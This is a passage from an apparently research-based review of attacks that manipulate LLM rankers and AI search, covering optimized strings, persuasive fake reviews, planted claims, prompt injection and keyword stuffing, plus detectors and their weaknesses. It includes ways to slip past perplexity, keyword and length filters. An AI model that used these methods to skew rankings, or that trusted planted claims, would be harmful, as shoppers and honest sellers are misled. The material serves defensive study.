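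TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is the jailbreak method that Pfrommer and colleagues adapted to rankings. Its search used the ranker an average of 74 times per target. When the same language model wrote one promotional text without seeing any rankings, the gain was 0.053, less than a third of TAP's, so testing texts against the ranker made a big difference. TAP's lead over the best rewrite is less certain, because it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the two methods were practically tied when GPT-4o-mini did the ranking.

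### Optimized strings

Optimized strings were the first of these attacks, and they performed worst in this comparison. Kumar and Lakkaraju used STS to produce their gibberish coffee-machine string. RAF, the method in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, optimizes strings for readability as well as rank. StealthRank, published in 2025, balances rank against fluency and avoids promotional words. Even so, Nimase and colleagues describe one StealthRank string as garbled text that ends in a direct instruction to the ranker, which makes it a prompt injection too.

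All three methods need access to the ranker's internal calculations, which they had in this test. Yet their gains were smaller than those of most of the rewrites, which another language model wrote without any contact with the ranker. This is probably because each method tuned its strings under its own prompt, while the test used a different one. An outside seller would usually face the same problem, since they wouldn't know the platform's prompt. Strings tuned on the prompt in use might do much better, but the researchers didn't test any. Results also varied between datasets. RAF reached 0.18 on one of them, and the STS software produced valid strings for only one.

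A further experiment shows how much the test setup matters. The researchers took strings that StealthRank's published software had produced and scored them twice, once with that software's own evaluation script and once under the shared rules. The mean gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, and on one dataset it fell from 0.43 to 0.03, although the strings were identical. (The table's figure of 0.031 is for new strings, made after the researchers corrected the software's prompt format.)

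The original script wrapped the prompt in a format meant for an older Llama model, and it presented the products and worded the query differently from the shared script. The shared rules also took the median over ten product orders. The researchers didn't vary these factors separately, so it isn't clear which caused the drop. Two of them had helped to create StealthRank, so they had no obvious motive to make it look weak. Other gains in this section that teams measured with their own scripts might also shrink under shared rules.

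### Arguments and testimonials

CORE, the method that produced the hose review, also writes step-by-step reasoning texts. Jin and colleagues tested both kinds of text, along with optimized strings, on 15 categories of Amazon products. Each list held ten search results, and the target product was always last. Without an attack, none of the four models tested ranked the target product in the top five.

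The best strategy put the target in first place 80.3% of the time on average, in the top three 86.6%, and in the top five 91.4%.

| Model | String: first place | Reasoning: first place | Review: first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 81% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude 4 | 34% | 83.5% | 82% |
| Grok-3 | 30.5% | 77% | 78.5% |

Normally the model under attack also wrote and revised the text. When a different model did part of this work, the target product still reached first place in at least about 70% of cases, so a seller wouldn't need to know which model does the ranking. However, CORE works on one query at a time, using the rival listings for that query. A real product competes in many searches against changing rivals, and these figures don't show how well one text would do across them.

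The strings did much better here than in GEO-BENCH, where none of the three string methods moved more than 10% of targets to first place. Neither team explains the difference. The setups differ in prompts, products and models, and the StealthRank experiment shows that changes in setup can change a result severalfold.

Jin and colleagues also compared the three kinds of text directly by adding a different kind to each of three products. When GPT-4o read the string first, the reasoning text second and the review last, it put the product with the review at the top 58% of the time and the product with the string at the top only 4% of the time. Position still mattered a great deal. When GPT-4o read the reasoning text first, the string second and the review last, it put the product with the reasoning text at the top 68% of the time and the product with the review at the top 26.5% of the time.

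The researchers describe this combination of text and position with a simple model:

log P(the item in position k ranks first) = f(text, query) − λk + c.

Here, f is the ranker's score for how relevant the text is to the query, λ is a penalty for each place further down the input, and c is a constant. For the tenth listing in the input to be as likely to rank first as the first listing, its f must be 9λ higher. The formula is a simplification, but it explains why the same text could seem to have a strong effect in the middle of a list and none at the end.

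Yu and colleagues later repeated the CORE attacks on 576 queries, 480 for Amazon products and 96 for web pages. The target was in the top three for 16.5% of queries without an attack, 47.0% with a reasoning text, and 66.7% with a review. It ranked first for 32.8% of queries with a reasoning text and 55.6% with a review. The baseline was only 7.1% for Amazon products alone, but the web page targets were often in the top three already, which raised the overall figure to 16.5%.

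These success rates are still large, but well below the original ones. The replication used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, both to write the texts and to rank the products, and allowed at most five rounds of revision. Because of these differences, the lower rates don't refute the original figures, but they suggest that 80% is a poor guide to results in a different setup. Three of the replication's four authors also worked on CORE, so it isn't independent confirmation.

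The attack also works much better when there is room for a long argument. On the same queries, targets reached the top three in 51% of cases with the full added text, but in only 17.5–19% when the researchers cut that text so that the whole listing was no longer than an honest one. The cut may have removed the most persuasive passages or left less text in the target's favour.

### Plain claims of being first

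A page can also assert, without argument, that a business is the best. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* compared such claims with instructions addressed to the model. The researchers asked two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, for recommendations such as the top five restaurants in a city, and saved the web pages the models found. They picked a real business that was usually missing from the answer, edited one saved page that mentioned it, and gave the model the same pages again in the same order.

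An automated attacker had up to 20 attempts with each of 23 editing techniques, though for half of the queries the researchers used only eight of the techniques. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. It never did so in 160 control runs with unedited pages, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The best comparison uses text that any visitor to the page could read. Claims, such as an editorial verdict or a ranked list with the business at the top, put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions in the same part of the page did so in 2 of 12. Claims also did better than instructions on average in link titles or image descriptions. This may be because Sonnet 5 sometimes recognized instructions as planted and named the page they came from, whereas a claim looked like ordinary web content.

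In one trial, the edits for a wildlife tour operator were in link titles and image descriptions rather than in the visible text. General praise got the business at best fourth place or an honourable mention, but invented review figures in the style of its rivals' real ones took it to second place and then to first. The model wrote that the business "markets itself as" top-rated when it ranked it second, but repeated the invented figures as fact when it ranked it first.

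Many of the other techniques also hid text, either in page metadata or in encoded form, so 62 out of 124 isn't the success rate for plain claims. The trials covered only eight combinations of query and model, with success rates from 26% to 100%. The researchers chose the eight techniques because they had worked earlier, which probably raised the overall rate.

Repeated attempts mattered here, as they did for TAP. Only 12 trials succeeded on the first attempt. The test doesn't show whether the attacker learned from the rankings or just had more chances to succeed. The winning edits put the business first again in 80.5% of 620 fresh runs, so the successes weren't mostly flukes.

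### Why rewrites work in one test and barely work in another

Stylistic rewrites, which restyle a listing's content or add supporting material such as quotations, are the closest of these methods to ordinary copy-editing. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced them in 2024 along with the term GEO. Yu and colleagues note that those rewrites raised a source's visibility in AI-written answers by up to about 40%. Visibility in an answer differs from rank in a list, though, and the two teams that measured rank got different results.

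In GEO-BENCH, the six strongest rewriting styles had mean gains of 0.079 to 0.125. Improving fluency, simplifying the language and adding technical terms gained at most 0.02, so the changes that helped mostly added apparent evidence or confidence. In Yu and colleagues' test of nine styles on Amazon listings, 7.1% of targets were in the top three before rewriting and 7.1–8.7% afterwards, depending on the style. Rewriting improved the target's rank in only 11–16% of queries.

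The wording of the rewrites probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them for both teams and many of the styles were the same. The choice of ranker explains part of it. Yu and colleagues ranked with GPT-4o-mini, which was also the hardest model to influence in GEO-BENCH, where adding statistics produced a gain of 0.090 with Llama but 0.048 with GPT-4o-mini. However, all six of the strongest rewrites had positive gains with GPT-4o-mini, so the ranker can't be the whole explanation.

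The target's position is a more promising explanation. Yu and colleagues always placed it last, where even clearly better text may not overcome the position penalty. In GEO-BENCH, the target appeared in different places across the ten shuffled orders, including places where a small improvement could lift it past a close rival. In the formula, a rewrite might raise f by one or two times λ, which would matter in the middle of a list but close little of a 9λ gap. CORE's long arguments apparently raise f enough to close that gap.

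The listings also differed. The Amazon data included prices, ratings and review counts, while the GEO-BENCH prompt gave only names and descriptions, so the ranker had less other information to weigh against the wording. Every GEO-BENCH item also served as the target in turn, whereas Yu and colleagues attacked only the last search result, which may already have been a worse match for the query.

The two results are therefore compatible. A rewrite can help a listing that is already competitive, but it does little for one at the bottom of a fixed list. Ranking the Amazon rewrites again in shuffled orders would be an easy way to test this explanation.

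### Inflated relevance

A listing can also rise by seeming relevant to everything. Yu and colleagues tested six kinds of short text on 120 Amazon queries each, with a single attempt per text. One kind, which they call use-case saturation, lists as many buyers and situations as possible. Their example begins, "Whether you're a DIY enthusiast or a professional mechanic", and then covers cars, trucks, motorcycles and RVs. Use-case saturation improved the target's rank in 17.5% of queries, though it contains no argument that the product is better than its rivals.

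Text stuffed with search terms was the most effective of the six. It improved the target's rank in 36.7% of queries and moved it into the top three in 14 of them. Invented expert endorsements improved the rank in 19.2% of queries and moved the target into the top three in four. Fake popularity improved it in 20.8% and moved the target into the top three in five. The top-three counts are small. A different stuffing method in the same paper, which rewrote the description around keywords, improved the rank in 13.1% of queries. Adding a block of matching text may work better than forcing keywords into the existing description, but the two tests also used different prompts and sets of queries.

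Keyword stuffing is an old trick from ordinary search engines, which match words more directly than language models do. It can still work on a model that reads the whole listing, which is a little surprising. It also isn't clearly dishonest in every case, because the listing for a hose that fits 40 vehicles should probably name them.

### Why models respond to these texts

The experiments show which texts move a ranking, but they give much weaker evidence of why. Models may respond to the same cues that marketers use on people, or they may rank text higher when it closely matches the query. Both explanations have some support.

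Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beware*, tested the first idea with lists of ten invented products, including coffee machines and cameras. They added a marketing cue to one description at a time, shuffled the products, and asked six models for suggestions 100 times. The models were three sizes of Llama, two versions of Claude, and Mistral Large 2.

Social proof, meaning evidence that many other people chose the product, was the most reliable cue. For each product, marketing experts wrote one sentence of social proof, such as a claim that it was the most popular choice among customers. Adding this sentence raised the recommendation rate by 22 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures include only the six to ten products per model with statistically significant changes, so they overstate the typical effect. Social proof also made up for a customer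 rating lower by an estimated 0.27 stars.

They also compared an advertised discount with a real one. In one version, they halved the product's price without mentioning the cut. In the other, they left the price alone and claimed a discount, which averaged about 26%. The claim led the models to recommend more products than the real price cut did. A model that sees only the current price cannot tell whether a claimed discount is real, though it could see that the halved price was lower.

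Describing a product as scarce (few items left) or exclusive (meant for a select group) usually made models recommend it less often. Exclusivity lowered the recommendation rate by 16 to 46 percentage points among the products with significant changes.

Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that models absorb human biases from their training text. Social proof fits that explanation, but scarcity doesn't fit it well, since marketers use scarcity because it works on people. A simpler explanation may be that models treat each cue as information. If thousands of people bought a coffee machine, it is probably at least decent. If only a few machines are left, or the machine is meant for a select group, it may be a poor suggestion for an ordinary shopper. The responses to social proof would then be fairly sensible if the claims were true, and the problem would be that the model accepts them without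 checking. The experiment can't tell these explanations apart, since it measured only which products the models recommended.

The effects were weaker for real products. On Amazon laptop listings, social proof significantly raised Claude 3.5's recommendation rate for three products, from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%. Real descriptions are longer and already full of sales language, so one more cue has less influence. The effect also depended on the type of query. When a user asked for products under $200, the models tended to sort by price, so persuasive wording could do little to change the order.

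The evidence for query matching comes from the stuffed listings and from another GEO-BENCH test. Nimase and colleagues ran the edited texts through a cross-encoder, a smaller model that scores how well each item matches a query. The summary written for LLM readers, which repeats the type of product, had the largest gain, 0.288. It also raised the target's rank with all four language models in the study. Matching the query more closely therefore seems to help with both kinds of ranker.

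Added quotations lowered the target's rank with the cross-encoder, by 0.103, but raised it with every language model. Added statistics did the same. The language models were evidently responding to something besides the match with the query, perhaps the appearance of evidence. This differs from a finding by Wan, Wallace and Klein, cited in the GEO-BENCH paper, that models weighing evidence on contested questions largely ignored stylistic features such as scientific references. The results may differ because choosing a product and judging a factual dispute are different tasks for a model.

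### From test lists to live AI search

Most of these experiments gave the ranker a fixed list that already contained the altered text. In live AI search, a page has to be found and selected before it can influence the answer. SIREN kept the saved pages fixed to isolate the effect of an edit, so its success rate doesn't include this step. It also cites recent evidence that attacks which work when a model receives the text directly may fail to get through retrieval and an earlier round of ranking.

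Some attacks developed on test rankings also work in deployed systems. Nimase and colleagues note that the tree-search attacks from Pfrommer and colleagues worked on production conversational search engines. Those attacks included planted instructions, so they are only partial evidence about harmless text. The Chinese promotional network that Tang and colleagues traced is closer to commercial practice. AI search systems cited its pages, but the study didn't measure how much the articles raised any client's rank.

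A seller's gain in ranking may also disappear when several sellers optimize their pages at once. SIREN cites C-SEO Bench, a benchmark of stylistic rewrites, for this finding. The studies that measured a single target's gain never promoted its rivals at the same time, although Filandrianos and colleagues paraphrased the rival descriptions in some tests. Their results therefore apply best to the first seller to try a method, before its rivals respond.

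## Why other defences against jailbreaks also fall short

Jailbreak research has also produced defences that look for garbled text, hidden instructions, suspicious phrases or unusual length, and others that change what the model receives without trying to find the attack. None of these depends on a list of harms, so they might work against manipulated listings that a safety classifier has no category for.

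Yu and colleagues tested four such detectors on the same CORE attacks and honest texts as their safety classifier, which had caught almost none of the attacks. They set any adjustable thresholds on separate data, aiming to flag at most 1% of honest texts.

| Detector | Recall: reasoning attacks | Recall: review attacks | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.3% | 0.664 |
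| Pattern filter with the researchers' own rules | 79.2% | 70.5% | 14.2% | 0.871 |
| Pattern filter with 20 patterns from the CORE paper | 88.9% | 34.4% | 19.6% | 0.739 |
| Length check (over 3,437 characters) | 87.2% | 80.2% | 1.1% | 0.988 |

The perplexity filter fails completely, and the pattern filters flag too many honest sellers. The length check looks excellent only because nobody tried to evade it.

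### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token, given the ones before it. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1 / (L − 1)) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) ],

where the sum runs from the second token to the last. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 30, the perplexity would be 30. A filter flags any text above a chosen threshold.

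Researchers proposed perplexity filters to catch jailbreaks that end in an optimized string of gibberish, which has a very high perplexity. Wang and colleagues note that, even among jailbreaks, the method is limited to attacks that use such unreadable strings.

A perplexity filter can also miss a short string in a long text. Suppose a listing has 400 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 30, and a seller adds a 20-token string with a perplexity of 5,000. The listing's perplexity rises only to about 38, because the formula averages over all the tokens. The windowed version of the filter avoids this by splitting the text into short blocks and using the highest perplexity among them. Yu and colleagues used blocks of ten tokens, so at least one block in this example would lie entirely inside the string and have a perplexity in the thousands.

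Windowing doesn't help with the hose review, which has no garbled block to find. The filter's AUROC of 0.664 is somewhat better than chance, but part of that advantage may come from length. The attacked listings were typically more than three times as long as the honest ones, and a longer text has more blocks that could be surprising.

Most manipulated text is less surprising to a language model than the text it replaces. Nimase and colleagues divided the perplexity of each edited listing by that of the original, so a ratio above 1 means the edit made the listing more surprising. The ratio was 0.69 to 0.77 for promotional text written by a language model, with or without repeated search, and 0.36 to 0.86 for the six strongest rewriting styles. The only styles with ratios above 1 were simpler language, technical terms and unusual words, and they barely moved the ranking. The likely reason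 is that language models wrote the edits, and one model's prose is predictable to another, while an honest listing full of part numbers and sentence fragments is harder to predict.

Reversing the filter to flag unusually predictable text wouldn't solve the problem. Rewriting a listing only to improve its fluency also lowered the ratio, to 0.86, but barely raised its rank. A reversed filter would therefore flag listings from honest sellers who used a writing assistant.

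Li and colleagues tested an ordinary perplexity filter in a pipeline that selects five of ten web pages and writes an answer from them. The filter moved flagged pages behind all the others. Seven optimization methods each rewrote one page per question, and an attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page. This measures citation rather than rank, but a page has to be selected before it can be cited. The average attack success rate across five models was 50.32% without the filter and 50.03% with it.

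The filter flagged 2.4% of the rewritten pages (15 of 616) and 4.5% of the honest ones (252 of 5,544), so a flagged page was less likely to be manipulated than a page chosen at random. The filter removed eight rewritten pages from the selection, but four others entered it because the filter had demoted honest pages ranked above them.

The 252 flags probably came from 36 distinct pages out of 792, because each question appeared seven times, once per rewriting method, with the same nine honest pages. The rate is still 4.5%, but the researchers had set the threshold at the 99th percentile of 120 other honest pages, so it should have flagged about 1%.

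### Where perplexity still works

Perplexity does expose the optimized strings that the filter was designed for. In Nimase and colleagues' test, the three string methods had ratios from 1.56 to 8.97, all above those of the strongest rewrites. But the people who write these strings know about the filter. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the search that rewards fluent wording. Its strings had perplexities of about 51 to 110, depending on the model and dataset, while strings from Kumar and Lakkaraju's older method ranged from about 1,700 to 196,000. Promotional text from TAP had even lower perplexities, from 13 to 35.

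Yu and colleagues ran their windowed filter on 1,776 published StealthRank strings. With the threshold of 20,000 they had chosen on their own product and web data, the filter caught 22% of the strings. It flagged almost none of the 429 honest descriptions from the same catalogue, so the threshold was higher than it needed to be. A threshold of about 8,757 would have flagged 1% of those descriptions and caught between 23% and 63% of the strings, depending on which model they came from.

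Yu and colleagues don't count that as a usable result, because they chose the lower threshold on the same texts they tested. A platform could get close to that result by calibrating the filter on its own catalogue, if most of the listings were honest. It would have to recalibrate for each catalogue and scoring method. Li and colleagues' threshold of 45.63 for whole pages can't be meaningfully compared with 20,000 for the worst ten-token block.

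A calibrated perplexity filter may therefore be worth running to check for strings, since it takes little compute. But the strings were the weakest attacks in the GEO-BENCH comparison, and a seller can avoid the filter just by using ordinary prose. Jin and colleagues measured the perplexity of their CORE texts because fluent text is harder for such detectors to flag.

### Prompt injection detectors

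A prompt injection detector looks for instructions in material that should contain only data. DataSentinel, published in 2025, gives a model a trivial task, such as repeating a secret word, together with the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the text has probably diverted it, as an injected instruction would. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier trained to recognize typical injections and jailbreaks.

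The hose review would probably pass a test like DataSentinel's. It describes a hose and gives the model no instructions, so a model asked to repeat a word should still repeat it. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument, but they inferred it from how the detector works and didn't run DataSentinel on their attacks. A trained classifier might flag some persuasive listings by accident, perhaps because phrases such as "choose this one" resemble commands. It would then flag some honest advertisements for the same reason.

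These detectors should be more useful against attacks that contain instructions. Some StealthRank strings end with a direct order to the ranker, and the camera page described earlier included an instruction to recommend only that camera. But sellers can drop instructions without losing much. In the SIREN trials, plain claims on the visible page put a business first far more often than instructions in the same place did.

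A claim can also be tailored to the query. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a shop that expects people to ask for the best and cheapest smartphone. If its website claims to sell that, a model is likely to recommend it, even if the claim is false. The researchers note that flagging such a page might require deciding whether convincing text is true. An injection detector cannot do this. Matching the customer's wording is also considered good practice in ordinary search optimization.

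### Keywords and patterns

A keyword filter is easier to understand than a neural detector and takes almost no computing power to run. Yu and colleagues tested two such pattern filters, which caught between 34% and 89% of the attacks, because reasoning attacks tend to proceed in steps and review attacks tend to compare products.

Honest sellers use the same words. The list from the CORE paper includes "first", "then" and "step", which also appear in assembly instructions. The researchers' own rules include "best" and "unlike". As a result, the CORE list flagged about one honest text in five, and the researchers' own rules about one in seven.

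Nimase and colleagues used a filter with a longer list of 24 words and 54 phrases, from "best" and "guarantee" to "force to top". It flagged only 6% of original texts on average, but the rate varied by subject, from none in two of the product datasets to 20% in a mixed collection that included news, debates and web pages. News articles often use listed words such as "first", "must" and "leading".

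The researchers also calculated how much of each method's gain in rank remained after the filter replaced every flagged text with its original.

| Method | Share of edited texts flagged | Mean gain before filtering | Mean gain after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite combining all styles | 74% | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| Promotional text found by repeated search (TAP) | 44% | 0.179 | 0.098 |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 40% | 0.105 | 0.042 |
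| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 31% | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| Rewrite with added statistics | 19% | 0.090 | 0.071 |

The filter nearly eliminates the gain from the combined rewrite but leaves most of the gain from made-up statistics, which can be added without promotional words. These figures also come from attackers who mostly weren't trying to avoid the listed words. The TAP attacker had instructions to avoid promotional words but used them in 44% of its texts, a rate that reflects the small model that wrote them more than the filter.

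StealthRank avoids listed words more systematically, by penalizing them during the search. In a small test on coffee machines, 62% of the strings contained a restricted word when the search optimized rank alone, but 6% did when it also penalized restricted words and awkward wording. The average rank was no worse with the penalties. Giving fluency much more weight raised the share to 88%, so evading a perplexity filter can make a string easier for a keyword filter to catch. The penalty was less effective in the main tests, where 10–48% of the final strings still contained a restricted word, compared with 50–76% of TAP's texts.

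A keyword filter can make an attack harder, but anyone who knows or guesses the filter's word list can rephrase. For example, an attacker can replace "best choice" with "Nothing else I tried came close", which makes the same claim without any of the listed words.

### The length check

The length check performs by far the best of the four detectors. It catches more than 80% of both kinds of attack, wrongly flags only 1.1% of honest texts, and has an AUROC of 0.988. If it performed as well against real sellers, a platform would hardly need anything more sophisticated.

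They reflect CORE's method of appending several paragraphs to a complete description, with no incentive to keep them short. The attacked listings were therefore far longer than the honest ones. This extra length was a by-product of the attack, and Yu and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker controls the length.

When the attacks were shortened so that each listing was no longer than a typical honest one, the length check's AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.51, which is chance, across three versions that kept different amounts of the added text. Without any defence, the shortened attacks put their targets in the top three 17.5–19% of the time, and the length check lowered that by at most 0.4 percentage points.

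Even so, the check weakens attacks. The shortened attacks succeeded little more than a third as often as the full ones, though their targets still reached the top three more than twice as often as Amazon targets did without an attack. A strict limit on description length would have a similar effect, and it would apply to every seller in advance instead of flagging some as suspicious afterwards.

Shorter attacks can pass the check without being cut. For each of their six simpler attacks, Yu and colleagues asked the writing model for a text of 120 to 220 words and appended it to the listing. Adding 220 words to an honest listing of median length would bring it to only about 2,600 characters, well under the cutoff of 3,437. These texts were weaker than CORE's, but they still moved some products up the ranking.

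### Changing every listing

A platform can also change every listing before ranking instead of trying to find the manipulated one. One method uses a language model to paraphrase each description in neutral language. It comes from work on jailbreaks, where rewording a prompt breaks an optimized string that works only if every token stays in place. Another method, truncation, keeps only the start of each description.

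Both defences work well against CORE. Yu and colleagues tested them on 240 attacks, 105 of which had moved a product into the top three.

| | Paraphrasing | Truncation to 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
| Attacked products left in the top three (48.7% without a defence) | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| Honest listings altered | 100% | 100% |
| Honest listings pushed out of the top three | 43 of 1,078 (4.0%) | 48 of 1,078 (4.5%) |
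| Average change in an honest listing's rank | 0.68 places | 0.82 places |
| Extra model calls per ranking | 10 | 0 |

Paraphrasing probably works here for a different reason than it does against jailbreak strings. The hose review doesn't depend on exact wording, but a neutral paraphrase would presumably lose much of its personal story and enthusiasm. Truncation works because CORE adds its text after the original description, so keeping only the first 500 characters usually removes the whole attack, but if a seller put the argument first, 500 characters of it would remain.

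Another part of the study supports this explanation. When a language model rewrote the entire description instead of adding text to the end, truncation blocked only 30 of 51 successful attacks, and paraphrasing blocked 35.

The 4.0–4.5% figure understates the harm to honest sellers because it is a share of all 1,078 honest listings, most of which had no top-three place to lose. The listings come from 120 queries, so at most 360 could have been in the top three. Of the honest listings that were, paraphrasing displaced at least 12% and truncation at least 13%. Some of these changes might be improvements, since the original ranking wasn't necessarily correct. But the seller still loses a place because the platform rewrote or shortened the product's description.

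Neither method distinguishes manipulation from legitimate editing. Yu and colleagues looked at 44 listings that had reached the top three after harmless changes of style, such as simpler wording. Paraphrasing pushed 30 of them (68%) back out and blocked 69% of the manipulative rewrites. Truncation pushed out 57% of the harmless ones and blocked 59% of the manipulative ones. Both methods appear to cancel the effect of recent editing, whether or not the editing was honest.

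They also don't identify suspected sellers, so the platform cannot warn or penalize them, and they can keep trying new texts at no risk. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for a small search tool that never deals with sellers, but it is a serious gap for a marketplace that has to explain its decisions.

### Warning the model

A developer can warn the model about the listings instead of changing them. Li and colleagues added a fixed instruction to the prompt of the model that writes the answer. They told the model to consider whether a page's wording seemed designed to influence which sources the model selected, to prefer claims that other pages supported, and not to cite a page merely for being more polished or comprehensive.

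On average, the warning reduced the attack success rate from 50.32% to 46.98%. It also reduced citations to honest pages, from 87.80% to 83.31% of the number they received when no page had been manipulated.

| Model | Attack success without warning | With warning | Honest evidence used without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.45% | 36.36% | 89.66% | 71.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.92% | 48.38% | 88.75% | 87.91% |
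| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.35% | 49.03% | 86.16% | 84.78% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.76% | 50.32% | 86.46% | 84.39% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.14% | 50.81% | 87.96% | 87.80% |

GPT-5.5 accounts for more than half of the average improvement. Attack success against it fell by a fifth, but so did its use of honest evidence, which suggests that the model mostly became less likely to cite anything. That doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a separate score for how much the manipulated page influenced the answer fell by a third. Claude Opus 4.8 was more selective, with a modest drop in attack success and almost no loss of honest evidence. The other three models hardly changed.

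The warning is difficult to apply because a model can't easily tell from the text whether a well-organized page with statistics and citations has been optimized or is simply good. The warning includes no guidance on telling the difference, so a model that follows it can end up distrusting good pages too. More specific guidance might work better, and Li and colleagues' own defence includes some.

### Search engines' own spam filters

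Search engines were fighting manipulation long before jailbreaks existed, and AI search inherits some of their defences. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how well these defences handle traditional search spam. They collected 1,000 spam sites from Google searches. The sites used tricks such as stuffed keywords, networks of linked sites, and pages that show search engines and visitors different content. The researchers then ran the same searches three times on each of nine AI search systems.

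The systems kept out 99.78% of the spam. In 15.7% of cases, they never searched the web. When they did search, retrieval excluded the spam site 98.2% of the time, and the model that wrote the answer left out 85.2% of the spam sites that remained. The share of spam that reached the answer was therefore 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148, or about 0.22%.

This doesn't show that AI search recognizes spam 99.78% of the time, because Chen and colleagues chose sites that had already succeeded on Google for one exact query, and most AI systems rewrite the query before searching. When they entered the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% of them failed to bring up the original spam site. Much of the protection may therefore be a side effect of rewriting the query. ChatGPT also avoided some spam by accident, often answering from memory because it didn't treat the user's words as a search.

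The researchers then designed seven strategies for AI search and built 50 product blogs for each. They added 50 plain blogs and 50 that used an old spam technique, for a total of 450 sites. One strategy was to guess how a system would rewrite the user's query and fill the page with those guesses. Another was to halve the average paragraph length.

The short paragraphs did best on most systems. If all nine kinds of site had been equally successful, each would have made up about 11% of the sites that appeared in final answers. Sites with short paragraphs made up 37.5% on Perplexity and 59% on GPT Researcher, but only 8% on Storm. Pages filled with guessed queries made up 25%, 24% and 16% on the same three systems, and the old spam technique made up less than 1% on all three.

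These figures are shares of the successes, not success rates, and the systems had been told to search only the researchers' own domain. The test therefore compares the strategies with one another and doesn't show that any of them could beat ordinary websites. The two strongest strategies targeted query rewriting and retrieval, while the two aimed at the answering model, tighter relevance and a question-and-answer format, had mixed results. Li and colleagues cite the test as evidence that manipulation aimed at the answering model succeeds where old spam fails, which these results don't quite support.

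The result still matters for detection because shorter paragraphs are almost impossible to object to. They add no gibberish, instructions, promotional words or length to the page, and many style guides recommend them.

Web search spam filters offer even less protection on a shopping site. They work mainly by keeping suspicious pages out of the candidate set, but a marketplace has already accepted its sellers' listings, so the hose was in the results before anyone added the review.

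## Detectors that ask whether a text is trying to persuade

The hose review argues for the hose by comparing it with its rivals, criticizing them by name and building up to a recommendation. It contains nothing that a safety classifier, a perplexity filter or an injection detector checks for. An LLM judge, a general language model that scores a text against written criteria, can check for the argument directly.

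Two teams have tested such judges on ranking manipulation. Yu and colleagues built SCI-Defense, whose judge scores a listing on five persuasion techniques. Nimase and colleagues added a judge to GEO-BENCH that labels, yes or no, whether a text is meant to influence a ranking system. Both judges separate much of the manipulated text from honest text, but their results differ sharply on some of the manipulated text.

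### The five persuasion devices

The judge in SCI-Defense is gpt-4o-mini with a long prompt. It reads a candidate product's whole listing and the names of up to 12 rivals, then returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of five persuasion devices. Yu and colleagues took the devices from research on influence, advertising, propaganda and deceptive reviews.

Honest listings also mention certifications and customer ratings, so a device's presence alone can't justify a high score. The prompt therefore describes an ordinary use of each device that should score low and a manipulative use that should score high.

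| Device | Should score low | Should score high |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | One certification stated plainly, such as "UL listed" | Stacked endorsements, such as "certified by 5 labs, trusted by experts" |
| Social proof | A normal rating field, such as "4.3 stars, 500 ratings" | "10,000+ buyers can't be wrong" |
| Scarcity and urgency | Shipping information, such as "ships in 2 days" | "Hurry! Only 3 left" |
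| Comparative claims | A factual difference, such as USB-C instead of micro-USB | An attack on an "overrated competitor" that "fails constantly" |
| Guided narrative | Prose that describes features | Numbered steps that end in "Final Verdict: pick this, rank it first" |

The judge does not check whether a claim is true or whether it suits the query. The researchers deliberately left out these checks because honest listings are full of specifications and compatible models, and a judge without the query and the catalogue would have to guess which were accurate. The hose review scores high because of its structure, and a truthful review with the same wording would get the same score.

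### From five scores to a verdict

SCI-Defense combines the five scores in two ways and keeps the higher result. The first is a weighted sum:

W = 0.25 × authority + 0.20 × social proof + 0.15 × scarcity + 0.20 × comparison + 0.20 × narrative.

The second is a boost that depends only on m, the highest of the five scores:

b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise.

The final score is S = max(W, b(m)), and the system flags a listing if S is at least 0.55.

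The judge gave the hose review 0.9 for guided narrative, 0.8 for comparative claims and 0 for the other three devices. The weighted sum is 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.34, which is too low on its own to flag the review. The boost is 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.65) = 0.65, so S is 0.65 and the system flags the listing. The hose then dropped from first place back to tenth.

The boost reflects the idea that one device used forcefully is evidence of manipulation even if the other four are absent. In practice, it nearly always decides the verdict. The judge scores in steps of 0.1. A highest score of 0.7 gives a boost of 0.53, just under the threshold, while 0.8 gives 0.59, which is over it. In effect, a listing fails when any device scores 0.8 or higher. This happened for 92.9% of the CORE attacks and 0.89% of the honest texts.

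Yu and colleagues fixed the weights and the boost in advance and never tuned them. They chose the threshold on a separate set of 288 attacks and 1,437 honest texts to maximize recall while keeping the false positive rate at or below 1%.

The ranker orders all the candidates as usual, and the software then moves flagged listings to the bottom without changing their text. The rest keep their order. The software also records the five scores, so the platform can give the seller a reason, such as attacks on named competitors, and the seller can contest it. The windowed perplexity filter and a relevance gate that compares a listing with its rivals run alongside the judge and use less compute than it does. A listing moves to the bottom if any of the three flags it.

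### Results on products and web pages

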